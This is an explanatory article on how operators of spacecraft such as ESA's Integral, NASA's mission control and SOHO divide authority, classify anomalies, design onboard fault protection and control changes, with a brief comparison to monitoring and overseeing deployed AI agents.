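# How operators of spacecraft and other safety-critical systems divide control, report anomalies and test changes, and what carries over to deployed AI

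## What it takes to operate a system that must not fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, harm the environment or destroy something very costly to replace. Spacecraft, nuclear power plants and air transport are the usual examples. After the designers have finished, a team has to operate the system for years or decades, watching its condition, sending it instructions and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Control rooms, written procedures and rules about who may do what grew out of that work.

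Spacecraft are an extreme case of this problem because almost none are touched again after launch. Integral, a gamma-ray observatory of the European Space Agency (ESA), is a useful example because its operating manual is public and its engineers have written about the day they nearly lost it. A Russian rocket launched it in October 2002 into a long, narrow orbit that takes about three days and carries it as far as about 150,000 kilometres from Earth. ESA planned for two years of observations, possibly five, but they lasted twenty-two. According to a note ESA later added to its page *Integral operations* (2006), the scientific work ended in March 2025, and controllers will monitor the satellite until it re-enters the atmosphere in 2029.

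### From sensor to console, and from plan to command

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a remote system sends to its operators about its own condition. On the Integral satellite, one such measurement is the speed of a reaction wheel, which is a motor-driven flywheel. When the wheel spins faster, the spacecraft turns the other way, so the onboard computer can point the telescope without burning fuel. Integral carries four of these wheels and normally steers with three. A sensor measures the wheel's speed, and the satellite's data-handling electronics send that number to the ground by radio along with many others.

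A ground station picks up the signal and passes it to ESA's control centre in Darmstadt, Germany. There the mission control software turns the raw numbers into named quantities on a screen, using a database that describes every item the satellite can send and every command it can receive. A mistake in the database could therefore put the wrong label on a correct measurement. Two analysts are assigned to maintain it, according to *Integral*, an account of the mission's ground organisation (Schmidt and Dreger, 2002). The Darmstadt centre processes only the readings on the satellite's health. The scientific data go on to a separate centre near Geneva, with notes on when they arrived and how clean the signal was.

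The spacecraft controllers on shift, who watch telemetry and send commands, form the console team. On a quiet night, that team may be one person. If the wheel speed leaves its permitted range, the controller has to recognise the problem and start the prescribed recovery procedure.

Commands go the other way, and planning for them starts months ahead. According to Schmidt and Dreger, the Darmstadt centre requests time on NASA's station in California about six months in advance. A month ahead, the flight dynamics team, which specialises in orbits and pointing, marks the hours in each orbit that are free for science. Two weeks ahead, the science operations centre fills those hours with observations, and flight dynamics adds what the satellite itself needs, using keywords that each stand for a set of commands. The flight control team has a timeline ready one week before the orbit begins and a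 command schedule three days before. It loads the schedule into the control system on the ground as the satellite passes Earth. The system then sends the commands automatically while the controller watches, with manual commands reserved for special circumstances.

Controllers therefore write very little themselves. ESA likens them to drivers, who use procedures that the engineers have written and a database that the analysts maintain. For Integral, those procedures are in ESA's *INTEGRAL Flight Operations Plan* (2003), which covers both normal work and contingencies. A contingency procedure is a response to a foreseen problem, written and approved before the problem occurs. The plan forbids anyone to depart from it during routine operations without permission from the spacecraft operations manager or a nominated representative.

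### What distance imposes

Ground stations can see Integral almost all the time, except for a few hours around the lowest point of its orbit, so the designers gave the satellite little independence. It cannot store its telemetry, and it can hold only a few commands for later execution, which the team uses for periods out of contact. If the radio link breaks, the operators lose both the readings and the means of responding. Many other missions have much less contact. A satellite in low orbit may pass over a given station for ten minutes or so at a time, and its operators must receive its data and send their commands in those minutes.

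Signal delay barely affects Integral, since radio waves cover 150,000 kilometres in half a second. A signal from Mars takes between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Earth. Controllers see a fault there minutes after it happens, and their commands take as long again to arrive, so the spacecraft needs fault protection, which is a set of onboard functions that respond to trouble without waiting for the ground.

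Repairs are also more limited on a satellite than on the ground. ESA's *Routine operations*, a description of daily work at Darmstadt, explains that engineers can examine or replace broken ground equipment by hand, while on the satellite they can load new software, switch from one unit to another, or change how they use what still works. They cannot alter the satellite's hardware after launch. Integral's original emergency mode was almost entirely hardware, so the team could not modify it when it stopped being useful. They had to design a replacement in software, and first tried it on the satellite on 3 March 2023, according to ESA's *Integral's new safe mode activates for the first time* (2023).

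Some commands also cannot be retried. A probe that fires its engine wrongly on arrival at a planet may be lost. Others become irreversible only later. In 2015, Integral's operators used four thruster burns to set up the satellite's re-entry in 2029. Five years after the burns, the thrusters became unreliable. Reaction wheels can turn a satellite but cannot change its orbit, so the operators no longer had a practical way to revise their decision.

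### An emergency, and the words for it

Around midday on 22 September 2021, a charged particle struck Integral's electronics and switched off one of the three reaction wheels in use. The wheel's spin passed into the body of the satellite, which began to turn. Onboard electronics detected the loss of control and fired the thrusters to turn the solar panels back towards the Sun, but the thrusters were too weak to hold the satellite there. *New Safe Mode for INTEGRAL Mission* (De Marco, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the engineers' account. By the time the team had assessed the situation, the satellite was tumbling, its panels had lost steady sunlight, and telemetry was arriving in fragments. The team first estimated that three hours of battery remained. Switching off all the scientific instruments added another two or three. The team then activated the spare fourth wheel to absorb part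 of the spin, and calculated in real time how much momentum to command into each wheel to turn the panels back to the Sun. *Three hours to save Integral* (ESA, 2021) puts the rotation at about 17 degrees a minute, five times the satellite's maximum when under control. The team sent the commands by late afternoon and they worked at once, but regaining full control took three more hours.

Operators have fairly exact words for such events, but they do not all use them the same way. An anomaly is an event or reading that departs from what was expected and may threaten safety or performance. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry, used a broader definition in its 2004 glossary, where an anomaly was any deviation from the expected situation. The current edition, ECSS's *Glossary of terms* (2023), has no entry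 for the word. NASA's *SHM/FM Methodology* (2010), a set of slides on managing the health of spacecraft, defines an anomaly as unexpected performance and a failure as unacceptable performance, so an odd reading from a wheel that still works is an anomaly but not a failure.

Definitions of "fault" do differ. ECSS defines a failure as the event in which an item stops being able to do its job, and a fault as the state of being unable to do it. A fault can result from a failure or exist beforehand and cause one. The NASA slides define a fault as the physical or logical cause of a failure. NASA's *Software Engineering Handbook* is closer to ECSS in defining a fault as an undesired state of the system. The problem with Integral's thrusters fits all three definitions. After one thruster underperformed in May 2020, engineers suspected that nitrogen had seeped through a membrane in the propellant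 tank and formed bubbles on the fuel side. That suspected fault remained in the system for sixteen months before the thrusters failed to steady the satellite.

Safe mode is a minimal configuration that keeps a spacecraft alive and reachable while people investigate a problem. ECSS also requires that the spacecraft be able to stay in it for a specified period without help from the ground. ESA's *Safe at last* explains that Integral's original safe mode switched off the instruments and needed the thrusters to turn the satellite to face the Sun. When the satellite entered safe mode in September 2021, the mode failed to keep it safe.

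Redundancy means that more than one unit or person can perform a function. ECSS distinguishes three arrangements for equipment. In cold redundancy the spare is powered off, in hot redundancy it is powered but idle, and in active redundancy all the units work at once, so losing one causes no interruption. None of these helps much against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several units together. The ECSS glossary gives the example of a satellite whose command receivers all lock up because they share the same sensitivity to radiation.

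Configuration control requires every change to hardware, software or procedures to be recorded, reviewed and approved. It starts from a baseline, which is an approved description of the system at a given date. Even a request for an exception counts as a change to that baseline. When something breaks and a team has to calculate wheel commands in real time while the battery drains, it needs to know exactly what software and settings are on board.

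### Restoring service and finding the cause

ESA says that after a failure it stabilises the spacecraft first and then looks for the cause. In September 2021, any other order would probably have lost the Integral mission. But stabilising a spacecraft is weak evidence that the cause has been found. A few hours after the rescue, while the team was meeting to plan its next steps, Integral began to rotate again. The operators repeated the recovery in a couple of hours, and by 1 October the instruments were observing. When ESA published its account in mid-October, it still did not completely understand the reason for the second episode. The leading suspicion was that Earth had blocked the cameras that find direction from the stars, and that the control system had mishandled the blockage.

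When a system still works after an anomaly, there is less pressure to investigate, which is dangerous. In *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, Leveson and Katz (2004) criticised organisations whose definitions let them class any strange behaviour as normal once somebody had accepted or waived it, even if nobody had found the root cause. An investigation can also get the cause roughly right and still misjudge how much the damaged part can do. Integral's engineers investigated the thruster trouble of 2020 and found a plausible mechanism, but they wrongly concluded that enough propellant remained in the pipes for at least one more safe mode.

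### Four jobs

Operators of critical systems tend to separate four jobs: running the system, diagnosing its problems, approving changes to it, and checking the other three. They do this mostly because pressure can distort judgment. Someone watching a battery drain wants commands sent immediately, and someone with a theory about the cause wants the theory to be right, so neither is in the best position to judge whether a proposed change is sound.

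On Integral, six controllers ran the satellite in shifts. Five engineers who knew the individual subsystems diagnosed problems, with help from flight dynamics and the manufacturer. The spacecraft operations manager had to approve changes to the spacecraft's procedures, database and software, and anything that affected more than one centre went to a configuration control board under the mission's lead scientist. (For recovery from serious anomalies, some organisations convene a separate anomaly review board of managers.) The organisation chart in the operating manual puts product assurance and safety in its own branch, outside mission operations. This separation matches the ECSS definition of an audit, which requires people who are not responsible for what they examine.

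The separation was far from complete. The operations manager led both the controllers and the engineers and also approved their changes, so one person held three of the four jobs. Staffing also grew thinner. In late 2007, ESA merged the team with that of XMM-Newton, an X-ray observatory of similar design. One engineer now covers both missions outside office hours, and one controller handles those two and a third. The remaining division is between roles, which costs less than a division between departments but gives less protection when one person holds several roles.

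A nuclear control room has the same console teams and written procedures, but its operators can send a colleague to look at a pump, and they must keep cooling the reactor long after shutting it down. Air traffic controllers also watch remote vehicles on screens and follow strict procedures, but they instruct pilots, who fly the aircraft and may depart from an instruction in an emergency.

Deployed AI, meaning an AI model in use by customers or inside the company that built it, is a newer case. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical values set during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run in a loop in which the model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The loop sometimes runs for hours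 with nobody approving the individual steps. Activity monitoring means recording those actions and any reasoning the model writes out, and having people or other programs search the record for behaviour the operators did not authorise. People now compare operating agents with operating spacecraft because the problems look alike. In both cases, operators know the system mostly through what it sends back, they must decide in advance what it may do unattended, and some of its actions may be impossible to undo, as when an agent deletes files or sends a message. One difference is that telemetry such as a wheel speed comes from a sensor built to measure it, whereas an agent's written reasoning comes from the same model the operators are trying to watch.

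## Who may act when something goes wrong

On Integral, one manager held much of the authority. NASA's control centre in Houston, which runs crewed missions, divides it among many more people in several rooms.

### The rooms in Houston

The flight director makes the decisions in real time and weighs the risks. Flight controllers, whose consoles each cover one subsystem, such as propulsion or communications, report to the flight director. Van Cise, a flight director, describes an unambiguous chain of command in *Insights from NASA's International Space Station Mission Control*. Space station programme managers oversee the flight director, and engineers and office staff support the controllers with slower analysis.

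Controllers request action in a set form. Under guidance from 1996, which Van Cise reproduces, they report what has happened, then the action they want and the deadline. A controller might report a failed heater and ask that the astronauts switch to the other one within ten minutes. The flight director can then approve the request in a word or two.

Controllers on the main floor also have specialists in back rooms. In the shuttle years, the communications officer answered to the flight director and had two back-room colleagues, who looked after the radio links and the onboard instruments and could also send commands. In NASA's *Flight Director Fables*, a former flight director recalls working the instrumentation desk during a long day of launch simulations. He sent the same command correctly on every run until the last, when he stopped checking his screen, got one keystroke wrong and turned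 off a transmitter. He was back in his old section the next morning. Dividing authority does little to prevent this kind of error, because he was allowed to send commands.

The Mission Evaluation Room is staffed by engineers who know how the spacecraft was designed and built. They diagnose problems and analyse data but do not operate the spacecraft. For Artemis II, the crewed flight around the Moon in April 2026, NASA planned 24 consoles in the room, usually with two engineers at each, drawn from NASA, ESA, Lockheed Martin and Airbus. They were to work in three daily shifts from two days before launch until the capsule was aboard the recovery ship. Flight controllers in another room were to operate the spacecraft and send the commands. NASA published this plan before the flight, but a Cosmos Observatory caption describes footage of the evaluation room's staff filmed during the mission, so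 the room did operate. Neither source describes a case in which the two rooms disagreed.

On the space station, the two groups can work together quickly. In March 2017, a thermal shield floated away during a spacewalk. According to Defense Media Network's *A Narrative Around the Details*, the ground team had a workaround ready within about an hour, using a cover the astronauts had removed earlier in the spacewalk. The manager of the evaluation room told the magazine that the teams often improvise like this and always discuss the risk first.

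### Decisions made before the flight

Flight rules are decisions made in advance about what to do under stated conditions, so that a team doesn't have to improvise or argue during an emergency, when it may not have time. Gemini 8 is the classic example.

On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in orbit, joining their Gemini capsule to an uncrewed target vehicle called the Agena. According to NASA, shortly before they passed out of radio range, Houston relayed an instruction for what to do if the Agena's attitude control system "goes wild". The joined vehicles began to turn at about the time ground controllers lost their signal.

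The fault was in the Gemini capsule, where thruster number 8 had stuck on. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report, Gemini VIII* (1966) states that the Agena's control system was pushing against the rotation, though too weakly to stop it, and that the rotation sped up when the crew switched that system off. They undocked about 15 minutes after the trouble began, and the capsule spun faster still. Within two minutes they had shut off the main thrusters and armed the Reentry Control System, a separate set of thrusters in the nose, which they used to stop the spin.

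That step ended the mission. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Gemini VIII's Near Disaster* (2021), the capsule needed the nose thrusters for its return, after it had shed the section that carried the main ones. When the crew came within range of Hawaii, telemetry suggested that they had used about two-thirds of the re-entry propellant, and the mission rules required an early return in that condition. During the same pass, the flight director announced that they would land in the western Pacific two orbits later, and the flight, planned for three days, ended in less than eleven hours.

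The telemetry understated the remaining propellant. NASA later calculated that about half was left and that cold gas had made one reading too low. The crew had also regained use of the main thrusters before returning. The rule still looks sound, because nobody on the ground could have known that the reading was wrong, and another failure in orbit would have left the crew relying on a partly used reserve.

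The Agena instruction and the re-entry rule were both decided in advance, but only the rule fitted what happened. The instruction assumed a particular fault in a particular vehicle, while the rule depended on the state of the re-entry thrusters, whatever had caused the crew to use them. An advance decision is more likely to fail when it depends on a guess about the cause. In December 2013, some pre-planned steps on the space station nearly froze its heat exchangers because they relied on a mistaken design assumption.

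A rule also needs people who are willing to follow it. *Flight Director Fables* includes a story told to new flight directors about John Hodge, who led the Gemini 8 team. In the story, Hodge followed the rule and brought the crew down without phoning his managers, and they never let him serve as flight director again. The writer doubts that the story is accurate or complete, but its moral was that flight directors should call the boss whenever a critical action can wait a few minutes, whatever the flight rules require. Hodge certainly had time to call, since almost three hours passed between arming the nose thrusters and firing the rockets that brought the capsule down. But an agreed rule loses much of its purpose if a flight director needs a manager's approval to follow it. Phoning only to inform the managers would have preserved that purpose.

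### An alarm at night in Darmstadt

An Integral controller alone on a night shift has much less authority than a flight director. ESA's February 2003 manual sets out what the controller may do.

The control software has soft and hard limits for each reading it checks, such as a temperature. A reading turns yellow when it passes a soft limit, then turns red and sets off an alarm when it passes a hard one. The controller must acknowledge the alarm. The controller notes the problem in the logbook and looks it up in a list of possible anomalies, which gives the severity and contingency procedure for each. The controller then follows the procedure as far as it allows, as some steps may be reserved for an engineer.

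The severity determines whom the controller must call.

| Severity | Meaning | Whom the controller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No danger to the satellite and no effect on the schedule | Nobody at once, unless in doubt |
| Medium | No danger to the satellite, but the planned operations may suffer | The on-call engineer |
| Major | Danger to the satellite | The on-call engineer and the operations manager or a deputy |

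ESA gives an out-of-range temperature as an example of a minor anomaly, and the fix may be as simple as switching on a heater. The controller then tells the next shift, and an analyst reads the logbook on the morning of the next working day and informs the operations manager. A controller who is unsure of the category uses the next higher one. This is sensible because failing to make a necessary call could mean losing the satellite, which is much worse than waking an engineer unnecessarily.

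The controller's role is less clear when an anomaly is not on the list. The first book of the volume on anomalies requires the controller to put the satellite into a predefined safe state and interrupt its schedule. The second has the controller call the on-call engineer, continue the schedule unless told otherwise, watch the affected subsystem and wait. Both books carry the same date, so neither is simply an update of the other. A controller could combine them by waiting if the anomaly looked harmless and making the satellite safe if it looked dangerous, but this would mean judging an anomaly the controller had just failed to identify. The first book also lets the controller decide when to resume the schedule, while the second has the engineer resume it.

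The people who detect a problem are not always allowed to act on it. Scientists at the data centre near Geneva have to detect any instrument fault that shows up only in the scientific data, but they cannot command the satellite. If the problem is not urgent, operators in Darmstadt put the instrument into a safe state, keep the other instruments running and leave the data centre to coordinate help from the instrument's builders.

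The controller has more freedom with the computers on the ground. If the control software fails, the controller may restart it or switch to the spare system without asking anyone, and calls for support only if neither works. ESA aimed to restore control of the satellite within minutes.

ESA also planned for a disaster, such as a fire, that put the whole control centre in Darmstadt out of action. It kept a reduced set of equipment at its ground station in Redu, Belgium, and the operations manager would decide whether to send a team there. If the satellite's safety was in doubt and nobody knew when Darmstadt would recover, the team would leave immediately. If the satellite was safe and the control centre was expected back within twelve hours, the team would not go. The plan allowed 36 hours to get Redu working, on the assumption that the satellite could survive that long alone, but the emergency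 of September 2021 left far less time.

### The crew, the response team and the review board

The most explicit version of this division comes from The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that advises the US government on space programmes. *Mission Assurance Practices for Satellite Operations* (Childers, 2013) sets out a scheme with three bodies, with contributors from Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and other companies. It is guidance for each programme to adapt, so it shows what experienced operators recommended rather than what they all did.

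The operations crew on duty at the consoles acts first. Its job is to check whether the satellite is safe and, if it is not, to make it safe using actions others have authorised beforehand. The conditions for starting those actions should be as unambiguous as possible, so that nobody starts them by mistake. The crew also checks whether the fault lies in the ground equipment, saves the data investigators will need and calls in the response team. It can declare a satellite emergency, which helps it get priority at ground stations.

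Childers gives six basic criteria for a safe satellite:

- The telemetry is believable and updates correctly.
- The satellite accepts commands, which the crew usually checks by sending one that does nothing.
- The crew understands any rotation or pointing error and has it under control.
- The crew understands the state of the power supply and has it under control.
- Temperatures are within limits, or the crew understands the exceptions.
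- The payload, meaning the equipment the satellite exists to carry, is also safe in its power, its temperature and anything else particular to it.

When the satellite is out of contact, the crew cannot check the radio links directly. It must instead be satisfied that no known fault would prevent contact on the next pass. (If the crew cannot declare the satellite safe, the anomaly goes into class A, the worst of three.)

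The anomaly response team, made up of technical experts, then looks for the cause. Its immediate aim is to get the satellite working again. The team builds a timeline, sorts the possible causes into a branching diagram and compares the recovery options by their likely effects. Before the team's leader takes a plan to management, every member present must agree or have their objection recorded. Agreement can be verbal when time is short, with the paperwork to follow.

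The anomaly review board, a group of managers, decides whether the plan goes ahead. Any configuration change to a safe and stable satellite needs the board's approval. The board can also send the team back for more work, and it judges whether the team has investigated the cause far enough.

The six criteria therefore largely determine who is in charge of the satellite. While it is unsafe, the crew may carry out its authorised procedures and the response team may make emergency changes, which the board reviews afterwards. Once the satellite is safe, the engineers have to ask the board first. Integral would easily have counted as unsafe during its rescue, so nobody would have needed a board's permission to send the wheel commands. The situation a few hours later, between the recovery and the second rotation, was harder to classify.

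Once a response team has investigated an anomaly and settled how to handle it, the decision in effect becomes a new flight rule. The crew can then repeat the authorised response whenever the specified conditions recur, without going back to the board.

Childers also stresses reach-back, the ability to call on the factory experts who know the satellite's subsystems. The operator has to arrange this by contract beforehand, decide how to summon the experts, and include them in rehearsals of any operation they will support. In his example, the operators of an unnamed satellite, Mission Y, had trouble with a receiver and switched to the spare without consulting the main contractor or the receiver's manufacturer. Years later, somebody discovered that a mistaken command had caused the problem. Childers adds that a defective software patch led to the loss of the satellite later in the mission, but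 his summary is too brief to show whether consulting the factory would have prevented that.

### What the separation prevents and what it costs

The clearest argument for a separate board comes from another of Childers's anonymous cases. On Mission X, a momentum wheel, which helps keep a satellite steady, was performing badly. The engineers tried powering it up again without a formal risk assessment or investigation plan, and it failed completely. Under the three-body scheme, they would have had to show the board what might go wrong before restarting a wheel that still partly worked. The wheel might have failed anyway, and Childers chose his cases to illustrate his advice, so we cannot tell from them how often a board prevents a loss. On Mission Z, an operator sent a command to the wrong satellite from the wrong console. A review board would not have helped there or in the shuttle trainee's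 case.

The response team and the review board are also less separate than their names suggest. According to Childers's summary, members cross over from the response team to the review board, so some people may judge their own recommendations. The response team's voters are its leader, the technical lead, the mission assurance manager and a representative of the command or the customer. The factory and subsystem experts on the team have no vote, but they can have an objection recorded.

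Mission assurance is the work of managing risk and checking quality throughout a project. Childers does not insist that satellite operations have a dedicated person for it, and holds the whole team responsible. Yet he gives a mission assurance manager a vote on the response team and criticises Mission X for leaving mission assurance out of the decision. A small operator could reconcile these positions by giving the role to someone with other duties, but that person may then be checking a plan they helped to write. The scheme also has no independent technical authority, meaning engineers who can refuse a change and do not answer to the programme's managers.

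Separate roles also fail when everyone accepts the same explanation. After a spacewalk in July 2013, astronauts found water in Luca Parmitano's helmet and blamed a leaking drink bag, and the ground team agreed. A week later, he went out again, and about a litre and a half of water filled his helmet and nearly drowned him. Investigators concluded that if anyone had challenged the drink-bag explanation, controllers would probably have seen the need to investigate before the next spacewalk, according to Defense Media Network.

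The most obvious drawback is delay, because the satellite may be earning or observing nothing while a response team is gathered, its plan is tested and a board meets. Childers recommends an on-call group of operators, engineers and managers for changes that cannot wait for the next meeting. Houston has moved much faster than usual when it had to. In May 2013, an ammonia leak on the space station suddenly grew, and the programme's managers decided to carry out a repair spacewalk within two days. Van Cise writes that spacewalks typically take at least twelve months to plan and train for, and that even urgent ones need at least nine days. The managers wanted to catch the leak while it was still visible, and before a crew member left for Earth.

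Van Cise acknowledges the danger of that decision. He cites the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's idea that people short of time trade thoroughness for efficiency, and Sidney Dekker's account of how specialist teams hand work to one another and make choices that are reasonable for their own part but wrong for the whole. Dekker's argument applies to any scheme that divides authority, because every division creates a handover. In Houston, many teams worked on the spacewalk over several shifts. Specialists had to check the work of others both within their own subject and in different ones, and anyone could object, even if that meant another team had to start again.

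The repair succeeded, but the circumstances were unusually good. Many of the controllers had worked together on three spacewalks the previous autumn, the astronauts knew the worksite well, and the pump was the only part they could have repaired if it was leaking. Van Cise warns that the success doesn't prove the team could do it again.

Lost knowledge is harder to recover than lost time. The engineers in the Artemis II evaluation room included people who had designed and built the spacecraft, but on a long mission such people change jobs or retire. By the time the space station had flown for two decades, the evaluation room's manager saw it as a challenge for the whole programme to write down what its experts knew. He also said that the flight controllers sometimes knew the systems as well as the engineers did. That makes it easier to cover for a missing expert, but the people flying the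 station and the people diagnosing it may then share assumptions.

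## What the spacecraft decides and what the ground decides

A spacecraft's own fault protection has to respond when flight directors and controllers can't find out about a problem in time to help. Designers decide before launch which problems to leave to the onboard system, and operators can later change part of that decision by switching individual protections on or off.

### From a bad reading to a response

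Fault protection begins with a monitor, which is software or electronics that repeatedly checks a reading. Suppose a monitor reads a battery's voltage once a second. The designers choose a threshold, say 25 volts, and a persistence count, which is the number of low readings in a row needed to trigger a response. If the persistence count is three, a normal reading after two low ones resets the tally to zero. After a third low reading in a row, the system might switch off the scientific instruments. If the voltage keeps falling, the system takes a stronger step, such as entering safe mode.

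The count is there because sensors and data links sometimes produce false readings. If one reading in a thousand is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that three particular readings in a row are all wrong is one in a billion. But a miscalibrated sensor is wrong every time, so a higher count only delays the false alarm, and a second sensor is more useful. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard for uncrewed spacecraft, forbids onboard fault detection from acting on a single sample and suggests using either consecutive samples or redundant readings. It also requires fault detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors.

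The response to a failure should start at the lowest possible level. If a message between two units fails, for example, the system might resend it before switching any equipment. A level that cannot handle a failure passes it to the next one up, and the ground comes last. To prevent endless switching between a main unit and its spare, ECSS also bars a local protection from switching to a unit already suspected of having failed. A reboot of the whole system might still bring that unit back into use.

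Childers gives an example with three fault levels. A level 1 fault does little or no lasting harm. The satellite fixes it or works around it, keeps operating and records a flag for the ground. Many such faults become level 2 or 3 if they persist. A level 2 fault may require the onboard system to reconfigure equipment, but it doesn't threaten the satellite's power, temperature or stability enough to endanger it. The satellite may go into a safe state but keeps its normal pointing. A level 3 fault could destroy the satellite unless the onboard system or the ground makes it safe. The response may put the payload on standby or turn it off, and may also shut down other equipment to save power.

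These levels describe the fault and the onboard response, while Childers's anomaly classes indicate how urgently people should act. If the onboard system handles a level 3 fault well, the ground may have only a class B anomaly to deal with, one step below the worst. For some red alarms, the crew is supposed to do nothing but watch for the level 3 response.

### The European levels

ECSS also grades how much of a mission's normal work a spacecraft can do by itself.

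| Level | What the spacecraft can do |
|---|---|
| E1 | Follow real-time control from the ground, with a limited ability to run stored commands for safety |
| E2 | Carry out a schedule that the ground has planned and loaded in advance |
| E3 | Adapt its operations by responding to events and running onboard procedures |
| E4 | Replan its own operations to meet goals |

Integral stored only a few commands, so it was close to E1. A spacecraft at E4 could receive a goal, such as a set of targets to observe, and work out the schedule itself.

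ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), the previous edition, had separate levels for handling failures. At F1, the spacecraft isolated the failed equipment, reported the problem and put itself in a safe state. At F2, it also returned to a working configuration and resumed its mission. A spacecraft could therefore, for example, replan its own observations but stop and wait for help after any serious failure.

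ECSS released a draft revision for public review in July 2024 and issued the final version on 15 October 2025, cancelling the 2008 edition. The final version keeps the four E levels almost unchanged but removes the F levels. The draft, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2024), kept the old wording, which applied the requirements for onboard recovery only to F2. The 2025 edition drops that limit and calls for whatever automatic recovery the mission needs. Designers can still choose between stopping safely and carrying on, but they now have to decide for each function instead of citing a level.

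The new edition also calls for each mission to state how many days the spacecraft can work normally without the ground, and how many it can survive in safe mode. For deep-space missions, it recommends that the spacecraft be able to survive in safe mode at least ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun lies close to the line between Earth and the spacecraft and disrupts radio contact.

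A spacecraft may enter safe mode by itself, but under ECSS the ground decides when it comes out. This makes sense because an unnecessary safe mode usually wastes some observing time, while leaving too early can expose the spacecraft to the original fault again.

### Comparing the times

The choice between an onboard response and a ground response depends mainly on how long the fault takes to do damage. The ground can deal with it only if

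time until damage > detection + wait for contact + signal down + decision + signal up + time for the remedy to work

Under ECSS standards, each mission sets a minimum reaction time for the ground, with separate values for critical and non-critical phases. The design may never require the ground to react faster than that, so the onboard system must handle any fault that would cause damage sooner.

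Suppose the solar panels of a satellite in low Earth orbit turn away from the Sun, leaving it with three hours of battery. (The numbers are invented.) The fault happens just after the satellite leaves its ground station's view. The next pass begins 95 minutes later and lasts ten minutes. The controller needs three minutes to recognise the problem and four to send the approved commands, and the signal's travel time is negligible. The commands arrive 102 minutes after the fault, when the satellite has 78 minutes of battery left to turn its panels back to the Sun.

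If the controller needs twelve minutes instead of seven, the pass ends before the controller can act. By the next pass, 190 minutes after the fault, the battery will have been flat for ten minutes and the satellite will be lost. At other times of day, the satellite may be out of contact with the station for many hours, and then even an instant decision would come too late. Designers have to plan for the longest gap between passes, so they would have the onboard system handle this fault.

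Real controllers may lose some of the pass before they start diagnosing the satellite. Childers notes that faults on satellites with short contacts are more likely to occur out of view, so the first sign may be that the satellite doesn't respond when it should. The controllers then have to rule out a problem with the ground equipment or the link.

If the same fault occurred on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, in continuous contact and with a signal delay of 20 minutes each way, the signals would take 40 minutes of the three hours. That would leave 140 minutes for people to understand the problem and for the remedy to work, so the ground would have a better chance than it had in low orbit, despite the greater distance. But if a stuck thruster would spin the spacecraft beyond recovery in ten minutes, the first sign of trouble would reach Earth ten minutes after the spacecraft was lost. An onboard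 monitor that needed three readings, one second apart, could respond almost immediately. In practice, contact with Mars isn't continuous, and for Voyager 1, whose signals take nearly a day to arrive, even a slow fault can become unrecoverable before the ground can respond.

How much a spacecraft decides for itself depends on more than its distance from Earth. Of the three ESA observatories that came to share one controller, Integral and XMM-Newton were older designs that relied mainly on the ground. The third, Gaia, which mapped the stars of our galaxy, handled most anomalies with its own software, according to *Multi-Mission Spacecraft Operations by a single operator* (Edirimanne, Coe and colleagues, 2023).

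ESA partly made up for the older designs by automating recovery procedures on the ground. Some of these start only after a controller approves them, so a person still makes that decision but doesn't have to send each command. But the procedures run on computers on Earth, and Edirimanne and colleagues warn that losing the link partway through a recovery could leave the spacecraft in an unknown or dangerous state.

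Sharing a controller can also lengthen the decision time in the comparison, because a controller busy with one spacecraft is slower to help another. ESA uses planning software to find times when a critical activity on Integral or XMM-Newton would overlap with commanding Gaia, and usually moves the Gaia work. Planners can't plan around anomalies in the same way, so better onboard protection on one satellite also helps the others by leaving the controller free to attend to them.

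### How SOHO's operators switched off a working protection

ECSS requires that the ground be able to disable almost any onboard protection, with exceptions such as fuses. Otherwise, a broken sensor might force a healthy spacecraft into safe mode again and again. But ECSS treats disabling entry into safe mode as a last resort. The spacecraft must guard against someone disabling it by accident, perhaps by requiring two separate commands, and its regular telemetry must always show whether safe mode is available. No routine operation may depend on turning safe mode off.

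SOHO, a solar observatory run jointly by ESA and NASA, got into trouble in 1998 after its operators disabled a protection for the wrong reason. Its emergency mode used hardwired electronics, separate from the main control computer, to fire thrusters and point the spacecraft at the Sun. Three gyroscopes measured roll, the rotation around the axis pointing at the Sun. Emergency mode used Gyro A to control roll, Gyro B detected excessive roll, and Gyro C normally supplied readings to the main computer.

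The operators had stopped Gyro A to reduce wear. Onboard software was supposed to restart it whenever the emergency mode began, but someone had modified a command sequence and left out the step that enabled the restart. NASA/ESA (1998), the report of the joint investigation board, attributes the omission to that person's lack of knowledge of the system. Nobody on the ground had noticed that the emergency mode now depended on a gyro that wasn't spinning.

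On 24 June, another faulty sequence left Gyro B on a setting that made its readings 20 times too high. The spacecraft was behaving normally, but at 7:16 pm (US Eastern time) the false reading set off the emergency mode. A persistence count would not have helped, because the reading was consistently wrong. The team corrected Gyro B's setting but missed the problem with Gyro A.

At 10:16 pm, the operators began the next step of the recovery, which used Gyro A to control roll. A running gyro shows a slight drift even when the spacecraft is still, so the software subtracts a correction. Gyro A had stopped and read zero, so subtracting the correction produced a false roll reading. The correction was less than three millionths of a radian per second, but over 15 minutes it added up to an apparent error of about 0.15 degrees. The computer fired the thrusters to remove the error. Gyro A could not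 detect the resulting motion, so the firing continued. Within 44 seconds, SOHO was rolling fast enough for Gyro B, now working properly, to trigger the emergency mode again.

The team now had one gyro reading zero and another showing a changing roll rate. An engineer from the spacecraft's manufacturer and the operations team's mission manager concluded that Gyro B was at fault, and the team switched it off. That removed the protection against excessive roll. The team then repeated the recovery, and the thrusters began spinning the spacecraft up again. At 12:38 am, the emergency mode was triggered a third time because the spacecraft's axis had drifted more than five degrees from the Sun. Without a true reading of the roll, the mode could no longer stabilise the spacecraft. Telemetry stopped less than six minutes later.

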